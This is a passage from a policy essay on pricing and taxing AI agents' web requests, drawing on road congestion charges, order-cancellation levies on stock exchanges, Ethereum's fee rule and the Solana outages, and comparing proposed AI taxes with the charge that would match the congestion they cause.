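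Some automated visits to websites are useful. An archive's crawler preserves pages that would otherwise disappear, and volunteers' bots remove vandalism from Wikipedia. A charge based only on server load would reduce these visits along with the wasteful ones.

### Taxing only the cancelled orders

France and Italy tried to tax only cancelled or changed orders above a threshold. Since August 2012, France has charged high-frequency traders 0.01% of the value of cancelled or changed orders beyond 80% of their orders in a day. From 2013, Italy charged 0.02% on orders cancelled or changed within half a second, above a threshold of 60%.

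The French levy exempted market making and covered only firms operating in France, while most large high-frequency traders were elsewhere. In *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity* (2017), Jean-Edouard Colliard and Peter Hoffmann found that trading volume fell in France, but attributed the fall to a separate 0.2% tax on share purchases that began on the same day. Italy also introduced its levy together with a tax on share purchases, so the levy's own effect is hard to measure.

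The Milan exchange had already introduced its own fee in April 2012, for traders who sent too many orders for each trade they made. Sylvain Friederich and Richard Payne found in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (2015) that trading there became more expensive, because fewer shares were on offer near the best price. A fee based on this ratio is also easy to game. A trader with 1,000 orders and five trades has a ratio of 200, and can halve it by making five more tiny trades.

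Oslo's exchange did better later that year. It charged for orders beyond 70 per trade, but didn't count orders that stood for more than a second or improved the price on offer. Kjell Jørgensen, Johannes Skjeltorp and Bernt Arne Ødegaard reported in *Throttling hyperactive robots* (2018) that traders sent fewer orders per trade while the cost of trading hardly changed. They think the exemptions explain why Oslo's results differed from those of other exchanges, though Oslo's market differs from Milan's and Toronto's in other ways.

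A website could copy the idea by charging only for repeat requests for a page that hasn't changed. The server can check when a page last changed, and judging by PPC Land's figures, such requests seem to make up more than half of legitimate crawling. An archive that fetched each new version once would pay nothing.

### A fee that moves every twelve seconds

Ethereum, the transaction network described earlier, measures the computing work in each transaction in units called gas and charges for each unit. Until August 2021 users guessed what to bid, and those who guessed too low could wait a long time. Since then the network has set a minimum price per unit, the base fee, which it recalculates after every block:

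new fee = old fee × (1 + (gas used − target)/(8 × target))

Because a full block holds twice the target, the fee rises or falls by at most 12.5% from one block to the next. If a block uses one and a half times the target, a fee of 20 becomes 21.25. Users set the most they will pay, and their transactions wait while the fee is above that limit. They can add a tip to have their transactions included sooner.

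In *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559* (2022), Yulin Liu and colleagues compared Ethereum before and after the change. Users waited less and could predict fees more easily, but fee levels hardly changed, as one would expect with the same number of people competing for the same capacity.

*Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon* (2021), by Daniël Reijsbergen and colleagues, studied the first month of Ethereum's EIP-1559 fee rule. It found that blocks met their target size on average but swung between nearly full and nearly empty, and that the fee rose too slowly when demand jumped.

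A simple example with similar users reproduces the swings. Suppose there are enough users to fill a block, and each will pay at most 10 per unit. At a fee of 9.5 they all transact, which fills the block and raises the fee to 10.7. Nobody transacts at that price, so the fee falls to 9.4 and they all return. Users with varied limits would drop out a few at a time as the fee rose. Agents that share an add-on, and with it a default spending limit, would behave more like the users with identical limits.

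The slow rise matters even more for the weather site, where the right charge in the busiest hour is 190 times the charge in a quiet one. If the fee rose 12.5% a block, with a block every 12 seconds, it would take 45 full blocks, or nine minutes, to climb that far, but the seven o'clock queue clears in thirty seconds. Even if the fee were recalculated every second, the climb would take 45 seconds. For a crowd that arrives at the same time every day, the site would do better to publish each day's prices in advance, as Stockholm does, and use a formula like Ethereum's for unexpected surges.

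### What happens when sending costs almost nothing

Solana, a rival network built to be fast and cheap, charges a basic fee of 0.000005 SOL (its currency), which has usually been a small fraction of a cent. In September 2021 a project sold a new digital token there, and bots trying to buy it sent so many transactions that the network stopped for 17 hours. On 30 April 2022 it stopped for about seven hours after bots competing to buy digital collectibles sent up to six million transactions a second.

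The low fee was only part of the problem. Senders paid only for transactions that made it into a block, so the millions that the network received and discarded were free to send, even though they used up the capacity of the computers receiving them. The sellers had also set a fixed price below what buyers would pay. If a collectible sells for $100 and is worth $600, the first buyer gains $500. A bot's owner could send 10,000 copies of the same order at a twentieth of a cent each, pay $5 for all of them, and still be $495 ahead.

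Metaplex, whose software ran many of these sales, responded by charging 0.01 SOL, 2,000 times the basic fee, for certain invalid attempts to buy. Solana's developers adopted both a price and a quota, adding priority fees and limiting how much traffic each sender could push through.

AI agents could easily start the same kind of race for concert tickets or doctors' appointments. If a ticket or appointment is worth hundreds of dollars, a charge per request would have to be very high to stop the race. Ticket sellers could remove the reason to hurry by holding an auction, or by taking names for a day and drawing lots. A lottery suits appointments better than an auction, provided each person can enter only once.

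Adding capacity doesn't necessarily help either. Flashbots, a research company that studies trading bots on blockchains, reported in *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) that bots used more than half the gas on the largest of a group of low-fee networks built on top of Ethereum, but paid less than a tenth of the fees. Many of their transactions only checked whether a profitable trade was available and found none. When the networks expanded, fees fell and more of these checks became worth making. Cook and colleagues cite the same pattern on roads, where new lanes have barely raised speeds because people drove more. If a volunteer rents a larger server and still charges nothing, agents could fill it by checking more often.

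### Setting a price for agents

| | Roads | Stock exchanges | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the price | Politicians | A regulator, an exchange or parliament | A formula |
| How often it changes | By a timetable that lasts for years | Monthly in Canada, rarely elsewhere | About every 12 seconds |
| Who gets the money | The state or a transport agency | The regulator, the exchange or the treasury | Nobody gets the base fee, and those who build blocks keep the tips |
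| How users avoid it | Exempt vehicles, hidden number plates | Trading from abroad, needless small trades | Moving to a cheaper network |

Ethereum destroys the base fee because whoever builds a block could otherwise secretly refund it to favoured users, as Tim Roughgarden explained in a 2020 analysis of the design. A website owner who keeps the congestion charge has a financial reason not to add capacity. With 95 requests a second and a charge of $2.11 per 1,000, the weather site would collect about $720 an hour. If the owner doubled the server's capacity and traffic stayed the same, the right charge would fall to half a cent per 1,000 and the income to less than $2 an hour. Stockholm and New York put their revenue into transport, which gives some protection against this incentive, and a rule that congestion income must pay for capacity would do the same for a website.

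The evidence from roads is most relevant to delay, because a server near its limit slows down in the same way as traffic on a crowded bridge. The percentages by which charges reduced traffic don't apply to agents, because an operator can usually cut requests more easily than a driver can give up a trip. But agents might hardly respond where a request is worth much more than the charge, as it was for the bots on Solana.

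New York's toll also benefited untolled roads, because the same trips used both kinds of road. Whether charging for websites would similarly benefit free sites is also uncertain. An agent that gives up a task because one site charges will also stop visiting the free sites it needed for that task, which reduces their load. But if the free site is a substitute, as Open-Meteo is for wttr.in, it gets the traffic instead.

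Collecting the money was comparatively easy in all three systems. A car has a number plate, a trading firm has an account with a broker or an exchange, and an Ethereum user must sign each transaction from an account with enough money to pay for it. Most web requests come with none of these. A site could get closest to Ethereum's arrangement by requiring payment with each request, as x402 does. Cloudflare's gateway checks the payment before the request reaches the site's server, and Solana's outages show why that helps.

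## Who would end up paying, and who could avoid it?

Whoever is legally required to pay a charge on agents may pass much of the cost on to others through prices. Economists call the final division of the burden the incidence of a tax. It depends on how easily buyers and sellers can change what they do, and hardly at all on who makes the payment.

### Who bears a 3-cent tax

Suppose users buy 1,000 agent tasks a day from operators at 10 cents each. Users buy 100 fewer tasks for each cent the price rises, and operators offer 200 fewer for each cent less they receive per task. The government then taxes operators 3 cents a task. The price settles at 12 cents, of which operators keep 9, because users then want 800 tasks a day and operators offer 800. The tax raises $24 a day. Users bear $16 of that and operators bear $8, although operators pay the full amount to the government.

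If users had to send the 3 cents themselves, operators would charge 9 cents and users would still pay 12 in total. The users' share of the 3 cents is s/(s + d), where s is the number of tasks operators withdraw for each cent they lose and d is the number users drop for each cent the price rises. Here that is 200/300, or two-thirds. The side less able to change its behaviour bears most of the cost, so people who couldn't do without their agents would pay nearly all of it.

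A corrective tax can still work when operators pass it on to users. Faivre and Cen point out that such a tax often works by raising prices, which reduces demand. It matters more whether the tax is charged per task or per request. Suppose each task takes 30 requests, and an operator could cut that to 10 by reusing saved pages, at a cost of half a cent per task. A tax of 3 cents per task gives operators no reason to reuse pages, so websites receive 24,000 requests from 800 tasks. A tax of a tenth of a cent per request would also come to 3 cents per task at first, but an operator who reuses pages would pay only 1 cent in tax and half a cent for the reuse. The price then rises to 11 cents, users buy 900 tasks, and websites receive 9,000 requests.

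### Where to send the bill

| Payer | Number of payers | Closeness to the harm | Easiest way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Millions | Chooses the tasks but seldom sees the requests | Using an agent that doesn't report them |
| Operator | Thousands of companies, plus everyone who runs an agent at home | Decides how often agents visit | Changing names or posing as a person |
| Developer | A handful for most agents | Can change every copy's defaults, but bills for tokens, not visits | Running a free model |
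| Cloud provider | A few large ones and many small ones | Can measure computing time and outgoing traffic | Owning the computers |
| Data centre | Hundreds or thousands | Can measure electricity use but not what the agents do | Building elsewhere |

The parties easiest to bill tend to be further from the harm. Billing them also gives their customers a reason to provide the service for themselves. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on bought AI services could encourage companies to develop their own models, and a tax on rented computing could encourage large firms to build their own data centres. For agents that a company hosts, such as Muse, the host is probably the best party to bill, because it knows who its customers are and can count the requests that leave its servers.

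Agents that people run on their own machines are the hardest to tax. Someone who downloads a free model and runs it with OpenClaw on a laptop buys no tokens and rents no server, so there is no charge to which a government could add a tax. The main token-tax bill in the US Congress tries to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), a company that deploys such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. A person at home would owe nothing, and neither would a company whose agents did work that nobody had done before.

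A tax on computers would fall mostly on people who run no agents. The remaining option is a fee collected at the website, which doesn't depend on where the model runs, though the site still has to tell agents from people.

### When the harm is in another country

Suppose a user in Texas has an agent whose model runs in Virginia, and the agent loads a page from a weather site in France. Virginia can tax the electricity the model uses and Texas can tax the sale of the AI service, but the agent's request adds to the queue at the weather site in France.

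The tax in Virginia is the easiest to escape. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours. At Virginia's rate of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, its operator owes $9.6 million a year before any refund, and could save that by building in another state. The agent would still visit the French site just as often. E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* reports that companies' threat to build elsewhere protected the industry's tax breaks in Virginia until other states also began to consider restrictions. In Leddy's survey, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, the Tax Foundation warns that ending federal tax breaks could push investment overseas. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute also worries about driving data centres abroad, but would start by ending the subsidies, because demand is strong enough for companies to build without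 them.

Charging where customers live would limit this kind of leakage, since people rarely move to avoid a tax on software. Faivre and Cen note that governments outside the United States already make sellers of digital services collect tax at the checkout. Neighbouring governments could also agree on a common rate. But a tax collected in Texas would still not discourage visits to the French site at seven o'clock, whereas a charge at the site would, wherever the user and the data centre are. The agent may then go to a free competitor, though.

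### What governments charge for now

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists possible levies on data centres, chips, data, AI products and automation. None of its 34 headings is a charge on requests to websites.

The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) took effect on 1 July 2026 and runs for two years. It covers electricity that data centres generate for themselves, so operators can't avoid the tax by producing their own. The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest in proportion to what each operator paid, so the industry's total bill stops growing once it uses more than about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At 60 billion, the tax would bring in $660 million, the state would refund about $60 million, and the effective rate would be 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. At 80 billion, the rate would be 0.75 cents. Virginia also kept a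 sales-tax exemption for data centres that was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026).

Ohio's utility regulator (PUCO, 2025) ordered the electricity company AEP Ohio to set separate terms for data centres, so that other customers wouldn't pay for power lines that data centres turned out not to need. Large new data centres must pay for at least 85% of the electricity they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, according to Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio's Landmark Data Center Tariff*. A data centre that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 therefore pays for 85.

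AEP Ohio's forecast of new demand fell from 30,000 megawatts to about 5,700 once developers had to commit money, according to WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*. Critics say the first figure was inflated, and a manufacturers' group has appealed against the tariff. The drop suggests that people ask for far more than they need when asking is free, much as the agents in Anthropic's job-queue test did. A clinic could likewise require a financial commitment if agents book appointments and then abandon them. In August 2026, PUCO (2026) went further by requiring AEP Ohio to buy electricity separately for any data centre that returns to its default supply, and to charge that data centre the whole cost.

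Two economists at the International Monetary Fund, Hebous and Vernon-Lin, proposed a much higher electricity tax in 2024, at 5.2 cents a kilowatt-hour, to curb carbon emissions and air pollution. *AI Cap-and-Trade* objects that the tax would penalise data centres that use clean power and encourage companies to relocate. A bill from Representative Andrea Salinas would charge 1 cent nationwide.

The token-tax bill is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which went to two House committees in August. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. According to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever was more, with higher rates if unemployment rose above 5%. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would instead tax "computational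 processing". Leahey (2026) finds it odd that this bill defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of data. A model can use very little computation or a great deal to process the same 10 kilobytes.

The table compares these levies with the right charge for the weather site. For electricity, it assumes that each request comes from one chatbot query using 0.3 watt-hours, within the range that *AI Cap-and-Trade* cites. The token-tax bill is for the 2,000-token page in the earlier example, at $3 per million tokens.

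| Levy | Status | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Salinas bill | Introduced in August 2026 | 0.3 cents |
| Virginia's electricity tax | In force until July 2028 | 0.33 cents |
| Hebous and Vernon-Lin's electricity tax | Proposal | 1.6 cents |
| Token-tax bill, 3% of revenue | Sent to committee in August 2026 | 18 cents |
| Ohio's tariff | In force, under appeal | No charge per request |
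| Right charge for the weather site | Hypothetical | 1.1 cents to $2.11 |

An agent's task may use much more electricity than a chatbot query, so the electricity figures could be several times too low. Raising them still wouldn't make these taxes vary with congestion. The tax in the token-tax bill happens to match the flat tax worked out earlier for the weather site, and like that tax, at most hours it would be higher or lower than the harm caused.

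### Who a charge could hurt

Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues that a tax on computing is about as inefficient as a tax can be, unless the aim is simply to have less AI. It would be a wasteful remedy for congestion, because it would also raise the cost of work that sends no requests to anybody's website, such as analysing a laboratory's data overnight. The objection is much weaker against a charge equal to the harm each request causes, which would stop only requests worth less than that harm. ALEC's *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, a model law for American states, opposes taxes that single out AI, but a congestion charge could apply to every automated request, including those from ordinary scripts.

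Large companies have some advantages under any tax because they can afford to build their own models and lobby for exemptions, while the people who would benefit from the tax are scattered. But Faivre and Cen expect a tax to burden small firms less than new AI regulations would, because every firm already files tax returns. Lawmakers often exempt small firms altogether. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed tax on AI companies, for example, applies only above $200 million in AI receipts, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. Exempting small senders would be a mistake at the weather site, where the whole queue comes from 3,000 small senders.

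Poorer users need protection that doesn't remove the reason to cut back. Suppose nine people's agents send 100 requests a day each and a tenth person's send 9,100. A charge of a tenth of a cent per request raises $10 a day, which is split equally so that each person gets back $1. The nine are each 90 cents better off and the tenth is $8.10 worse off, but all ten still save a tenth of a cent for each request they drop. Virginia chose a different kind of rebate for its carbon charge on electricity. Bacon's Rebellion's *Assembly To Data Centers* says households and the smallest businesses will get back whatever their utility charges them. If the refund matches each household's own charge, the charge gives it no added reason to save electricity. An equal rebate avoids this problem, but it has to be paid to people rather than agents, for example through tax records, because an operator could create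 any number of agents to collect it.

The token-tax bill would exclude some research and nonprofit uses from the tax, according to PRIA's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. But a researcher's crawler slows a website as much as anyone else's, so an exemption would leave other visitors waiting. A charge that varies by hour would instead let researchers collect pages at night for almost nothing.

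The revenue does not necessarily go to the people harmed. Virginia's first $600 million goes into its general budget, Salinas would allow spending on public lands and housing, and the token-tax bill would pay for jobs. None of that would help the volunteer pay for a larger server. Even money meant for the people affected may help few of them. Shillcock (2026), in *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit*, reports that $8.4 million from five data-centre companies would help only about 21,000 people, with roughly $400 each.

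Like Canada's fee on trading messages, a charge on agents can be too high because it ignores the good they do for others. Suppose agents send curl's maintainers twenty reports. Each takes $75 of the maintainers' time, and one describes a real flaw whose repair is worth $10,000 to curl's users. The average report then costs others $75 and brings them $500. A $75 fee per report would cover the maintainers' time but discourage people from looking for flaws. A $75 deposit, returned if the flaw is real, would work better. Someone who had checked a report and was 90% sure of it would expect to lose $7.50, while someone who sent twenty unchecked reports would expect to lose $1,425. Michigan's similar deposit scheme for bottles had a 95% return rate after a year, according to *AI Cap-and-Trade*. But curl's maintainers would keep the deposit whenever they rejected a report, so they would need someone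 independent to settle disputes.
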